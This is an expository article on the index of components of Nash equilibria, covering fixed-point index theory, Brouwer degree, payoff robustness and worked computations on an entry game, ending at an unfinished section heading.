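# The index of a set of Nash equilibria: definition, invariance, and what a zero index implies

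## Connected sets of Nash equilibria and the question of robustness

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by switching alone. Some games have infinitely many equilibria, which form connected sets such as lines, surfaces or loops. The index of such a set is an integer, possibly negative or zero. It is roughly a count, with plus and minus signs, of the equilibria that replace the set when the game is slightly disturbed. The idea comes from topology, specifically the study of fixed points, which are the points that a function sends to themselves.

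Game theorists care about small changes in payoffs because nobody knows the payoffs of a real situation exactly. An economist's estimates for a model of competing firms contain errors, so a prediction that disappears when a payoff changes in the fourth decimal place is of little use. In their 2004 draft *Characterization of Hyperstability*, Govindan and Wilson give this as one reason to require that nearby games have nearby equilibria.

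### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of pure strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Players randomise independently, so every combination of mixed strategies gives each player an expected payoff. With two pure strategies, a mixed strategy is a number between 0 and 1. With three it is a point in a triangle, and with more it is a point in a simplex, the higher-dimensional analogue of a triangle. A profile lists one mixed strategy per player. The set of all profiles, Σ, is a convex solid, so it has no holes.

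A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the highest expected payoff available, given what the others do. The best-reply correspondence, BR, assigns to each profile σ the set of all profiles in which every player replies optimally to σ. BR is a correspondence rather than a function because BR(σ) can contain more than one profile. When two pure strategies tie for best, for example, every mixture of the two is also a best reply. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of BR, meaning a profile σ that lies in BR(σ). John Nash defined it in papers of 1950 and 1951 and proved that every finite game has at least one. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, motivate the definition by supposing that there is an established way of playing the game and asking what it must be like for a rational player who knows about it to have no reason to depart from it.

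### The entry game

*Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2024) uses a small game that illustrates most of the main points. Player 1 first chooses whether to stay out or go in. Staying out ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 2. If player 1 goes in, both players choose simultaneously, player 1 between L and R and player 2 between l and r. Both want to match, but player 1 prefers (L, l) and player 2 prefers (R, r). In the table, player 1 chooses the row, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

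| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Whatever player 2 does, Out earns player 1 exactly 2 and R earns at most 1, so Out strictly dominates R. A strictly dominated strategy is never part of a best reply, pure or mixed, so no equilibrium uses R and we can ignore that row when looking for equilibria.

Each remaining profile is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability that player 1 plays L rather than Out and q is the probability that player 2 plays l. These pairs form a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis.

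Player 1 gets 3q from L and 2 from Out, so L is better when q is above 2/3, Out is better when q is below 2/3, and player 1 is indifferent when q = 2/3. Player 2's reply matters only if player 1 enters. Once R is removed, entering means playing L, against which l earns 1 and r earns 0. The expected advantage of l over r is therefore p, so l is player 2's only best reply when p is positive, and player 2 is indifferent between l and r when p = 0.

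If p is positive, then q must be 1, so player 1 strictly prefers L and p must also be 1. This is the profile (L, l), at the top right corner of the square. It is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would do strictly worse by changing strategy. If p = 0, player 2 is indifferent between all values of q, and staying out is optimal for player 1 as long as q is at most 2/3. These equilibria fill the lower two thirds of the left-hand edge. In all of them, player 1 stays out because player 2 would answer entry with r at least one time in three, which makes entering no better than staying out.

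### Why equilibria come in connected sets

The entry game has two components, the corner and the segment. A component is a maximal connected set of equilibria, meaning that a path of equilibria joins any two of its points and no larger set of equilibria containing it has this property. A component may be a single point (such as (L, l)), a segment, or a more complicated shape. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023), in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, discuss a game with three strategies for each player, due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose equilibria form one closed loop.

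The segment exists because player 2's strategy doesn't affect anyone's payoff when player 1 stays out, so q can take any value at which player 1 doesn't prefer to enter.

In a payoff table filled with arbitrary numbers, exact ties of this kind practically never happen. Govindan and colleagues call a game generic if it has finitely many equilibria, each of index +1 or −1, and the payoffs that violate this form a set of lower dimension than the space of all payoffs, like a line in a plane. Larger components still matter because the order of moves can force ties, as it does in the entry game. Out ends that game before player 2's choice counts, so (Out, l) and (Out, r) have the same payoffs whatever numbers one writes at the ends of the game tree. McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, makes the general point that well-behaved isolated equilibria are typical among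 all payoff tables but may be untypical among the tables that arise from a given tree.

The number of components is always finite, and this is easiest to see with two players. Let I be a set of pure strategies for player 1 and J a set of pure strategies for player 2. Consider the profiles in which player 1 uses only strategies from I, player 2 uses only strategies from J, and every strategy in either set is a best reply to the other player's strategy. Each such profile is an equilibrium. The conditions on each player's probabilities are linear equations and inequalities that don't involve the other player's probabilities, so these profiles form a convex set, which is connected (or empty). Every equilibrium belongs to such a set, with I and J the strategies that the players actually use. There are finitely many ways to choose I and J, so the equilibria are a finite union of connected sets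 and have finitely many components. In the entry game, I = {Out} and J = {l, r} give the whole segment.

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of probabilities, and the pieces need not be convex. The set of equilibria is still defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and such a set always has finitely many connected components. Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986 that the set of equilibria has finitely many components in every finite game.

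### Two kinds of robustness

Requiring a single equilibrium to survive every small disturbance is too demanding, and the same problem arises for fixed points in general. Consider the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that leaves every point where it is. Suppose we pull every other point slightly towards some point x*. The new function can be as close to the old one as we like, and x* is its only fixed point. Since x* can be any point in the interval, no single fixed point of the original function survives every small change, although each small change leaves at least one fixed point. Kinoshita (1952), in *On Essential Components of the Set of Fixed Points*, used this example to argue for considering whole components of the set of fixed points.

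To apply this to a game one needs a continuous function whose fixed points are the equilibria. In the entry game without R, the advantage of L over Out is 3q − 2 and the advantage of l over r is p. Let each player shift probability towards the better strategy, by half the advantage:

p′ = p + (3q − 2)/2

q′ = q + p/2

with each result cut off at 0 or 1 if it would leave the interval. Neither number moves exactly when (p, q) is the corner or lies on the segment. (Faruk Gül, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti gave the general recipe in 1993: add each pure strategy's payoff to its probability, then go to the nearest point of the simplex.)

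One can perturb either the function or the payoffs. *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* (Pahl, 2026) compares the two resulting notions of robustness.

- A component C of fixed points of a continuous map f from Σ to itself is **topologically essential** if, for every open set U that contains C, there is a δ > 0 such that every continuous map from Σ to itself that stays within δ of f has a fixed point in U. The definition carries over to BR if one measures closeness by the graphs.
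- A set C of equilibria of a game is **payoff-robust** if, for every open set U that contains C, there is a δ > 0 such that every game with the same players and strategies, and with payoffs within δ of the original ones, has an equilibrium in U.

Many papers use "essential" without a qualifier for the second property, and some use it for both, which makes the literature harder to read.

The strict equilibrium (L, l) is payoff-robust. Each player loses 1 by switching to the next best strategy, so (L, l) remains an equilibrium as long as every payoff changes by less than 1/2. The Out segment is not payoff-robust. If player 2 receives a bonus ε > 0 at (Out, l), so that the payoffs there become 2, 2 + ε, the advantage of l over r becomes p + ε(1 − p), which is positive for every p. Player 2 then always plays l, player 1 responds with L, and no equilibrium remains near the segment, however small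 ε is.

Topologically essential components are payoff-robust. A small change in payoffs changes the map only a little, so a component that survives all small changes of the map also survives all small changes of payoffs. The Out segment is not payoff-robust, so it is not topologically essential either.

The other direction is harder because most nearby maps do not come from nearby games. In the entry game without R, changing the payoffs can only turn player 2's advantage p into another expression of the form a + bp. A nearby map can replace it with any continuous function of p and q whose values stay close to p. In principle, a component might therefore survive every small change of payoffs and still vanish under a nearby map that no payoff table produces. Because the index is defined using maps, this difference determines how much economists can learn from it about robustness to payoff changes.

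### How the subject developed

In topology, M. K. Fort defined essential fixed points in 1950, Kinoshita extended the notion from points to components in 1952, and Barrett O'Neill worked out how essential sets relate to the existing fixed-point index in 1953. McLennan suspects that O'Neill's paper led mathematicians to lose interest in essential sets as a separate topic.

Game theorists took a long time to notice the topological theory. Von Schemde recounts in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games* that Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced robustness to payoff changes in 1962. Lloyd Shapley applied the index to equilibria of two-player games in 1974. His version grew out of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds an equilibrium by following a path along the edges of a polyhedron. A year later Reinhard Selten began the systematic study of equilibria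 under perturbations. He perturbed the players' strategies and did not use the topological theory.

Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that a theory of robust play has to select sets of equilibria rather than single ones. They proposed hyperstability, which requires payoff-robustness even after one adds duplicate strategies (extra pure strategies that copy an existing pure or mixed one). McLennan recounts with some exasperation that the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, prompted by a first version of their paper, reinvented methods that were essentially Kinoshita's, and that economists discussed the approach for more than a year before anyone came across the 1952 original.

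Ritzberger (1994), in *The Theory of Normal Form Games from the Differentiable Viewpoint*, then defined the index for components of equilibria in general games. He treated the equilibrium conditions as a vector field on the set of mixed strategies, and used the index to pick out components that withstand small payoff changes. Several different maps have the equilibria of a game as their fixed points, and it was not obvious that they all give the same index. Wilson and Govindan (1997) took up that problem in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*. In other work from the same year, they asked whether a component can withstand small changes to the payoffs but not to the map. Hauk and Hurkens (2002) gave an example of a game where this happens.

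Later work asked whether allowing duplicate strategies closes the gap between robustness and a nonzero index. Von Schemde's thesis at the London School of Economics studied two-player games with an outside option, such as the entry game, while Govindan and Wilson independently studied the general case. Their published answer, *Essential Equilibria* (2005), concerns uniform hyperstability, which is stricter than hyperstability because a single tolerated perturbation size must work for all games that differ only by duplicates. For hyperstability without that uniformity, Pahl and Pimienta still described the general statement as a conjecture in 2024, and they proved it for two-player games that come from a tree with generic payoffs.

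## The fixed-point index of a continuous map

The index is defined first for continuous maps and then extended to correspondences such as BR. When a map sends an interval to itself, one can read the index off its graph.

### Maps of an interval

Let f be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. The fixed points of f are the points x where its graph meets the diagonal, so they are the zeros of the displacement map d(x) = x − f(x).

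If d(x) = x − f(x) has a positive slope at a fixed point, the graph of f passes from above the diagonal to below it as x increases, and the fixed point has index +1. If d has a negative slope, the graph passes from below to above, and the index is −1. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, illustrates the rule with a curve that crosses the diagonal three times, with indices +1, −1 and +1. These sum to +1, as the indices always do when the curve crosses the diagonal at every fixed point. Since f takes values between 0 and 1, d cannot be positive at x = 0 or negative at x = 1. If neither endpoint is a fixed point, d starts below zero and ends above it, so it crosses zero upwards exactly once more than downwards.

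The signs keep the count stable as the map changes. Dancer explains this in *Degree Theory* with the function x² − t. Suppose the displacement d has this form near some point, with x measured from that point. When t is negative, there is no fixed point nearby. When t = 0, there is one, where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it. When t is positive, there are two, and d slopes down at −√t and up at √t. The number of fixed points goes from 0 to 1 to 2 as t increases, but the signed count stays at 0, provided that the touching point counts as 0.

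An isolated fixed point inside an interval has index +1, −1 or 0, because d either changes sign there, in one of two directions, or keeps its sign. Pahl and Pimienta draw a crossing of index −1 followed by one of index +1, then pull the graph to one side of the diagonal so that both disappear. The total index over that stretch is 0 before and after, so the total alone does not show whether the stretch contains two fixed points or none.

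### The sign rule in several dimensions

In m dimensions the displacement d(x) = x − f(x) is a vector, and its Jacobian, the m × m matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope. A fixed point is regular if the determinant of this matrix is not zero there, and its index is then the sign of the determinant. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) uses this definition for equilibria of games. Close to a regular fixed point, d behaves like a linear map. The determinant is positive if that map preserves orientation, as a rotation does, and negative if it reverses orientation, as a reflection does.

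For an example, suppose that player 1 in the entry game has already gone in, so that only the simultaneous choice remains. Let p be the probability of L (the alternative is now R) and q the probability of l. L earns player 1 3q and R earns 1 − q, so the advantage of L is 4q − 1. For player 2, l earns p and r earns 3(1 − p), so the advantage of l is 4p − 3. If each player shifts probability by half the advantage, as in the map for the full game, then

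p′ = p + (4q − 1)/2

q′ = q + (4p − 3)/2

and neither number moves at p = 3/4, q = 1/4. The displacement is (−(4q − 1)/2, −(4p − 3)/2). Its first component falls by 2 per unit of q and doesn't depend on p, while its second falls by 2 per unit of p and doesn't depend on q. The determinant is therefore 0 × 0 − (−2)(−2) = −4, and this mixed equilibrium has index −1.

### The degree, and fixed points that are not regular

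The determinant is zero at a touching point. It is also zero along a line of fixed points, because d doesn't change in the direction of the line. The sign rule gives no answer in these cases, but the Brouwer degree does, and the two agree wherever the sign rule applies.

Let U be a bounded open set with no zero of d on its boundary. Without this condition, a tiny change in the map could push a zero out of U and change the count. If every zero of d in U is regular, there are finitely many, and the degree of d on U is the sum of their signs. If some zero is not regular but d is smooth, we replace the equation d(x) = 0 by d(x) = y for a very small vector y, which amounts to replacing f by f + y. By Sard's theorem, almost every y makes all the solutions regular, and the degree is then the sum of their signs.

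Dancer proves that all regular y close enough to 0 give the same sum. The proof uses a smooth function φ that vanishes outside a small cube around 0 and has total integral 1. If the cube contains none of the values that d takes on the boundary of U, the integral over U of φ(d(x)) times the Jacobian determinant of d at x is the same for every such φ. If φ also vanishes except very close to a regular y in the cube, then by the change-of-variables formula each solution of d(x) = y contributes +1 or −1 to the integral, according to its sign. The sum of signs for y therefore equals the integral, which doesn't depend on y.

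The degree of a continuous map is defined as the degree of any smooth map sufficiently close to it. All such smooth maps have the same degree, because the straight-line homotopy between any two of them has no zeros on the boundary.

The index of f over U is the degree of its displacement map on U. The index of an isolated fixed point, or of a component of fixed points, is the index of f over any U that contains it and has no other fixed points in its closure.

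In two or more dimensions an isolated fixed point can have any integer as its index. For example, consider the map f(z) = z − z² on the plane, with points written as complex numbers z. The displacement z − f(z) is z², so 0 is the only fixed point. The Jacobian determinant of z² is 4|z|², which is zero at the fixed point, so the sign rule doesn't apply. A slight shift of the map changes the displacement to z² − ε for a small positive ε. The shifted map has two fixed points, √ε and −√ε. The determinant is positive at both, so each has index +1, and the index of the original fixed point is their sum, +2.

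The same method gives the index of a continuum of fixed points. McLennan considers the map of [0, 1] that fixes every point of the segment [1/3, 2/3], sends points below 1/3 to 1/3, and sends points above 2/3 to 2/3. Pulling all the map's values slightly towards a point x* in the segment, as in Kinoshita's example, leaves only x* fixed, and d has a small positive slope there. The segment therefore has index +1, whichever x* we choose.

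The procedure is harder to carry out without a formula as simple as these. As Pahl points out for games, there is no general rule for how small the perturbation has to be or for finding all the fixed points it creates.

### Properties of the index

Most arguments about the index rely on a few of its properties instead of determinants. In each property, U is an open set with no fixed point of the map on its boundary.

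- **Constant maps.** If f sends everything to one point of U, its index over U is +1. The displacement is x minus a constant, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix, with determinant 1.
- **Additivity.** If disjoint open subsets of U together contain all the fixed points in U, the index over U is the sum of the indices over the subsets. This holds because the degree is a sum over points.
- **Excision.** One can discard any part of U that contains no fixed points. This is additivity with a single subset, and it means that only the behaviour of f near its fixed points matters. If U contains no fixed points at all, one can discard everything and the index is 0, so a nonzero index guarantees a fixed point in U.
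- **Homotopy.** A homotopy is a continuous deformation of one map into another. If no map along the way has a fixed point on the boundary of U, the index over U doesn't change. In Dancer's proof the degree varies continuously during the deformation, and a whole number that varies continuously is constant. Small changes to a map are a special case.
- **Multiplication.** If f acts on one set of coordinates and g on another, the index of the combined map is the product of the two indices. The Jacobian splits into two blocks, and its determinant is the product of theirs.
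- **Commutativity.** If f goes from X to Y and g goes from Y to X, then "f, then g" has the same index over U as "g, then f" has over the corresponding subset of Y. For linear maps A and B this is the identity det(I − AB) = det(I − BA), which holds even if X and Y have different dimensions. The property allows changes of coordinates. Nussbaum (1971), in *A Geometric Approach to the Fixed Point Index*, also uses it to show that if f takes all its values in a smaller well-behaved set, one can calculate the index inside that set.

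These properties determine the sign rule. Brown (1970), in *An Elementary Proof of the Uniqueness of the Fixed Point Index*, derives the signs from a similar list without using any earlier definition of the index. In one dimension, if the fixed point is at 0 and d has a positive slope there, multiplying f by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 shrinks it to the constant map 0. This creates no fixed point at the ends of a short interval around 0, so the index is that of a constant map, +1.

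If d has a negative slope, there is a small ε with f(−ε) below −ε and f(ε) above ε. Brown alters the map to the right of ε so that its graph comes back down across the diagonal before the point f(ε). This adds one fixed point, of index +1. On the interval from −ε to f(ε), the graph now lies below the diagonal at both ends, so the map can be continuously deformed to a constant smaller than −ε, which has no fixed point in the interval. The total index over the interval is therefore 0, so the original fixed point has index −1.

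### Fixed points on the edge

The definition of the degree requires f to be defined on an open set around each fixed point. But f is defined only on the set of strategy profiles Σ, and many equilibria lie on its boundary because some player leaves a pure strategy unused.

A retraction solves this. It is a continuous map r from the surrounding space to Σ that leaves every point of Σ where it is. The surrounding space is the flat space that Σ spans, in which each player's numbers still add up to 1 but may be negative. One example of a retraction sends each point to the nearest point of Σ. We can then replace f with the map that applies r and then f, which is defined on the whole surrounding space. This map has the same fixed points as f, because all its values lie in Σ, so its fixed points do too, and r leaves points of Σ unchanged.

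Ignoring the extension can give the wrong index. Let f(x) = x² on [0, 1], with fixed points 0 and 1. Extend the map by sending points below 0 to 0 and points above 1 to 1 before squaring. The displacement is then x below 0, x − x² on [0, 1], and x − 1 above 1. It changes from negative to positive at 0, so that fixed point has index +1. It is positive on both sides of 1, so the graph of the extended map touches the diagonal there without crossing it, and the index is 0. This is consistent with the slightly smaller map 0.99x² having no fixed point near 1. Applying the slope rule without the extension would wrongly give an index of −1 at 1, because x − x² has slope −1 there.

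The index does not depend on the choice of retraction. Pahl deforms any retraction into any other along straight lines. Since Σ is convex, every map along the way is also a retraction onto Σ, so the fixed points stay the same and the homotopy property applies. McLennan reaches the same conclusion from commutativity, an argument that also covers nonconvex sets.

In the game that follows entry, player 1's advantage from L at (L, l) is 3 and player 2's advantage from l is 1, so the map pushes p and q well past 1 and the cut-off returns them to exactly 1. The same happens at every nearby profile, so the map is constant near (L, l) and the index there is +1. The same reasoning gives (R, r) an index of +1. The mixed equilibrium has index −1, so the three indices sum to +1.

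### Why the indices add up to +1

Let f be any continuous map from a compact convex set C to itself, and let c be a point of C. For t between 0 and 1, define

f_t(x) = (1 − t) f(x) + t c

The map f_t is f at t = 0 and the constant map with value c at t = 1. Because C is convex, every f_t takes its values in C. We extend the maps by a retraction onto C and take U to be a large ball with C in its interior. Every fixed point of every f_t lies in C, so none lies on the boundary of U. By the homotopy property, f has the same index over U as the constant map, which is +1. If the fixed points of f fall into finitely many components, as the equilibria of a finite game do, the indices of the components add up to +1 by additivity.

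Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows, since a map without fixed points would have total index 0 rather than 1. If all the fixed points are regular, their number must be odd. The proof relies on convexity. A circle is not convex, and rotating it by a quarter turn leaves no point fixed.

The rule often gives an index that would take some effort to calculate directly. Govindan and colleagues discuss a game in which two players choose among three options and each earn 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. It has seven equilibria. In three of them both players choose the same option for certain, in three they mix equally over the same two options, and in one they mix equally over all three. The three pure equilibria are strict, and each has index +1, again because the map is constant nearby.

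We can compute the index of the equal mixture over all three options with Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map. Each player has two free coordinates. If u and v are small deviations by players 1 and 2, the displacement is (−10v, −10u). This linear map has determinant +10,000, so the index is +1. With one free coordinate each, as in the game after entry, a displacement of the same form has a negative determinant. The remaining three equilibria differ only in the names of the options, so by commutativity they share one index. The total has to be +1 and the other four equilibria contribute +4, so each of the three has index −1.

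Economists also use the rule to prove that an equilibrium is unique. If every fixed point is isolated and has a positive index, there can be only one, since two would bring the total to at least 2. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) applies this argument to a bargaining model, where most of the work is showing that each fixed point has index +1.

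## Admissible neighbourhoods and the index of a set of equilibria

The fixed-point index applies to continuous maps, but BR is a correspondence. We could instead use a continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria, such as the one that shifts probability towards the better strategy, but there are many such maps and no obvious reason to prefer one.

In an appendix to their 2004 draft, Govindan and Wilson define the index from BR itself, following a method from McLennan's *Fixed points of contractible valued correspondences* (1989). They replace BR by a continuous map whose graph is very close to BR's and take the index of that map around the component. Most of the work is in defining "very close" so that every such map has the same index.

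### An open set around the component

Let C be a component of equilibria of a finite game. We first choose an open set U of profiles that contains C and whose closure contains no other equilibrium. Such a set always exists because there are finitely many components and each is closed, so C lies at a positive distance from all the other equilibria. We can take U to be the set of profiles less than half that distance from C.

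Such a U is an admissible neighbourhood of C. No equilibrium lies on its boundary, because the boundary belongs to the closure of U but does not meet C.

"Open" and "boundary" are relative to the set of profiles Σ. In the entry game, the Out segment is the set of profiles with p = 0 and q at most 2/3. Let U be the part of the square with p below 1/2 and q below 5/6. The part of the square's left-hand edge with q below 5/6 is in U and not on its boundary, because there are no profiles to the left of it. The boundary of U has only two sides, p = 1/2 and q = 5/6. Where p = 1/2, player 2's only best reply is q = 1, but q is at most 5/6 there. Where q = 5/6, player 1's only best reply is p = 1, but p is at most 1/2 there, so neither side contains an equilibrium. The equilibrium (L, l) lies outside the closure of U.

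We can leave out the strategy R and work in the square. Since R is never part of a best reply, all the values of BR lie in the square, and we can choose nearby maps whose values also lie there. By commutativity, such a map has the same index in the square as in the full set of profiles.

### Nearly best replies

The graph of BR is the set of pairs (σ, τ) in which τ is a best reply to σ. A profile σ is an equilibrium exactly when (σ, σ) is in the graph, just as a fixed point of a function on an interval is a point where its graph meets the diagonal. No equilibrium lies on the boundary of U, so the graph of BR contains no pair (σ, σ) with σ on that boundary. The graph and the set of these pairs are both closed and bounded, so they are a positive distance apart. The second step is to choose an open set W of pairs that contains the graph but none of these pairs.

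Games have a convenient family of such sets, which Govindan and Wilson use to prove their main theorem. For μ > 0, call τ a μ-reply to σ if each player's strategy in τ earns less than μ below the best payoff available against σ. Let W(μ) be the set of pairs (σ, τ) in which τ is a μ-reply to σ. W(μ) contains the graph of BR, and any open set that contains the graph also contains W(μ) when μ is small enough.

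The set W(μ) can serve as W if, at every profile on the boundary of U, some player is at least μ short of the best payoff available. In the entry game, player 2's shortfall at the profile (p, q) is p(1 − q). Player 1's is p(2 − 3q) when q is below 2/3 and (1 − p)(3q − 2) when q is above 2/3. On the side where q = 5/6, player 1's shortfall is (1 − p)/2, which is at least 1/4 because p is at most 1/2. On the side where p = 1/2, player 2's shortfall is (1 − q)/2 and player 1's is |3q − 2|/2. The larger of these two is smallest at q = 3/4, where both equal 1/8. The largest μ that works is therefore 1/8.

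### A nearby map and its index

The third step is to find an open set V inside W, still containing the graph of BR, with the following property. Whenever two continuous maps from Σ to itself have their graphs in V, there is a homotopy between them that keeps its graph in V throughout. (Pahl's *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* (2022) requires only that the homotopy stay in W, which is enough for the argument below.)

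Govindan and Wilson obtain V from McLennan's general theorem, but for BR we can check directly that V = W(μ) works. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own strategy, so if two strategies each fall short of the best payoff against σ by less than μ, every mixture of them does too. Therefore, if the maps f₀ and f₁ both have graphs in W(μ), so does (1 − t)f₀ + t f₁ for every t between 0 and 1. These maps form the required homotopy from f₀ to f₁.

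The index of C is then the index over U of any continuous map f from Σ to itself whose graph lies in V.

Such a map exists because a best reply to one profile is a nearly best reply to every profile close to it. Govindan and Wilson show that if changing σ by a distance β changes payoffs by at most Mβ, then a best reply to σ falls at most 2Mβ short of the best payoff against any profile within β of σ. We can cover Σ with finitely many balls of radius less than μ/(2M) and choose one best reply to the centre of each ball. Let f(σ) be a weighted average of the replies chosen for the balls that contain σ, where the weight of each ball varies continuously with σ and falls to zero at the edge of the ball. Then f is continuous, and f(σ) is a μ-reply to σ because every reply in the average is one.

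### Why the choices do not matter

The definition involves choosing f, V (together with W) and U. None of these choices affects the result.

Suppose f₀ and f₁ both have graphs in V, and consider the homotopy that joins them inside V. If some map in the homotopy had a fixed point σ on the boundary of U, then (σ, σ) would belong to V and therefore to W, which contains no such pair. So no map in the homotopy has a fixed point there, and by the homotopy property f₀ and f₁ have the same index over U.

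Suppose instead that two people choose different sets V and V′. Then V ∩ V′ is also an open set that contains the graph of BR, so there is a continuous map f whose graph lies in both V and V′. Both people can therefore calculate the index from the same map f.

To show that the index does not depend on U, first suppose that one admissible neighbourhood of C contains another. The part of the larger one's closure that lies outside the smaller one is closed and contains no equilibrium. We can therefore choose W small enough that it contains no pair (σ, σ) with σ in this part. Any map f with its graph in W then has no fixed point there, so by excision f has the same index over both neighbourhoods. If neither neighbourhood contains the other, we can compare each with their intersection, which is also an admissible neighbourhood of C.

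McLennan shows that this is the only index for correspondences that agrees with the usual index on continuous maps and stays the same under any small enough change in a correspondence's graph.

### Where the shape of the best replies matters

The set BR(σ) is convex for every σ, because a mixture of best replies is a best reply. The construction uses convexity twice, once to find a map close to BR and once to join any two such maps by a homotopy. Without convexity or a similar condition, both steps can fail.

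The first can fail if player 1 in the entry game cannot randomise. The best reply is then Out (p = 0) when q is below 2/3, L (p = 1) when q is above 2/3, and either one at q = 2/3. A continuous function that goes from near 0 to near 1 must take the value 1/2 somewhere, but no point of this graph has a height near 1/2, so no continuous function has a graph close to it. With mixed strategies, the graph also contains the vertical segment at q = 2/3, which joins its two parts.

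The second step can fail even when nearby maps exist. One example is the correspondence that assigns the whole unit circle to every point of the ring of points in the plane whose distance from the origin is between 1/2 and 2. Its fixed points are the points of the unit circle, so none lies on the edge of the ring. The constant map with value (1, 0) has its graph inside the graph of the correspondence, and its single fixed point has index +1. Another map whose graph lies inside moves each point straight inwards or outwards to the unit circle and then rotates it by a quarter turn. This map has no fixed points, so its index is 0. The two indices differ, and no homotopy that keeps its values on the circle joins the two maps.

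The construction does not require convex values, because McLennan's 1989 theorem requires only that each value of the correspondence be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point within itself. A convex set is contractible because one can pull all its points along straight lines to one of them. A crescent is contractible but not convex, and a circle is not contractible. The theorem applies when the domain consists of finitely many simplices fitted together, and one can always divide Σ this way.

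BR doesn't need the more general version, but some other equilibrium concepts do, such as sequential equilibrium. This is a stricter concept for games with an order of moves, and it also specifies what players believe at positions that play never reaches. McLennan had shown that the sequential equilibria of a game are the fixed points of a correspondence with contractible values.

### The index of the Out segment

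We can now calculate the index of the Out segment. Player 1's best reply depends only on q and player 2's only on p, so we look for a map of the form

f(p, q) = (φ(q), ψ(p))

where φ replaces player 1's best reply and ψ replaces player 2's. Player 1's best reply jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 2/3. Let φ be a ramp of slope 5 centred there, which is 0 up to q = 17/30, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from q = 23/30 onwards.

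Player 2's best reply is q = 1 whenever p is positive, and anything at all when p = 0. So ψ has to be close to 1 except when p is very small, but it can start from any value c between 0 and 1. Let

ψ(p) = c + (1 − c) min(1, p/d)

with d = 0.1, so that ψ climbs from c at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.1 and stays there.

Player 1's shortfall from playing φ(q) against q is at most 0.0375, a maximum reached a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ramp. Player 2's shortfall is (1 − c)(1 − 10p)p for p up to 0.1, which is at most 0.025. Both are well below 1/8, so for every value of c the map is close enough to BR to give the index of the segment.

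Start with c = 0. At a fixed point, p = φ(q) and q = ψ(p). There are two fixed points in U.

Near (0, 0), the map sends (p, q) to (0, 10p). If we multiply the second coordinate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0, every fixed point still has p = 0 and therefore q = 0, so (0, 0) remains the only one nearby. The deformation ends at a constant map, so the index is +1.

The other fixed point lies on the sloping parts of φ and ψ, where p = 5(q − 17/30) and q = 10p, so p ≈ 0.058 and q ≈ 0.578. The displacement is (p − φ(q), q − ψ(p)). Its first component changes by 1 per unit of p and −5 per unit of q, and its second by −10 per unit of p and 1 per unit of q. The determinant of these rates is 1 × 1 − (−5)(−10) = −49, so the index is −1.

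The total over U is +1 − 1 = 0.

Now take c = 1. Then ψ is always 1, so any fixed point has q = 1, which lies outside U. There are no fixed points in U, and the index is again 0. (This ψ is also player 2's exact best reply in the game with a small bonus at (Out, l), where no equilibrium remains near the segment.)

We can connect the two calculations by raising c gradually from 0 to 1. While φ(c) = 0, the point (0, c) is a fixed point, and it moves up the left-hand edge of the square as c grows. Any other fixed point in U must have p between 0 and 0.1, because ψ(p) = 1 for larger p. On this range, q = ψ(p) is a straight line from (0, c) to (0.1, 1), and p = φ(q) is a straight line from (0, 0.567) to (0.1, 0.587). If c is below 17/30 ≈ 0.567, the first line starts below the second and ends above it, so they cross exactly once. If c is above 17/30, the first line stays above the second, so they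 never meet.

| c | Fixed point on the edge (index +1) | Fixed point inside the square (index −1) | Determinant at the inside point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.058, 0.578) | −49 |
| 0.3 | (0, 0.3) | (0.039, 0.575) | −34 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0.014, 0.569) | −24 |
| 17/30 | both at (0, 0.567) | both at (0, 0.567) | none |
| above 17/30 | none | none | none |

The two fixed points approach each other, merge at (0, 17/30) and disappear, like the two zeros of x² − t as t falls through 0. They stay away from the boundary of U throughout, so the total index stays at 0 by the homotopy property. They merge at 17/30 because the ramp φ begins there. With a steeper ramp they would merge closer to q = 2/3, the upper end of the segment.

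### The same segment in a different game

The index of a component depends both on the component and on how players reply near it. Suppose we swap player 2's payoffs after L, so that player 2 gets 1 from r and 0 from l. If p is positive, player 2 now plays r, and player 1 then prefers Out, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles on the Out segment, and (L, l) is no longer an equilibrium.

The set U is still admissible, and φ can stay as it was. Player 2's best reply is now q = 0 for every positive p, so we let ψ(p) fall linearly from c at p = 0 to 0 at p = 0.1. If c is below 17/30, the line for q = ψ(p) starts and ends below player 1's line, so the only fixed point is (0, c), with index +1. If c is above 17/30, the point (0, c) is not a fixed point, because φ(c) is positive. The line for ψ starts above player 1's line and ends below it, so they cross once. The slope of ψ there is −10c,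 so the determinant is 1 + 50c, which is positive, and the index is again +1.

In this game the segment has index +1, and no choice of c removes the fixed point. In the original game, player 2 responds to a small probability of entry with l, which encourages more entry, but after the swap player 2 responds with r, which discourages it.

### Unions of components, and single points

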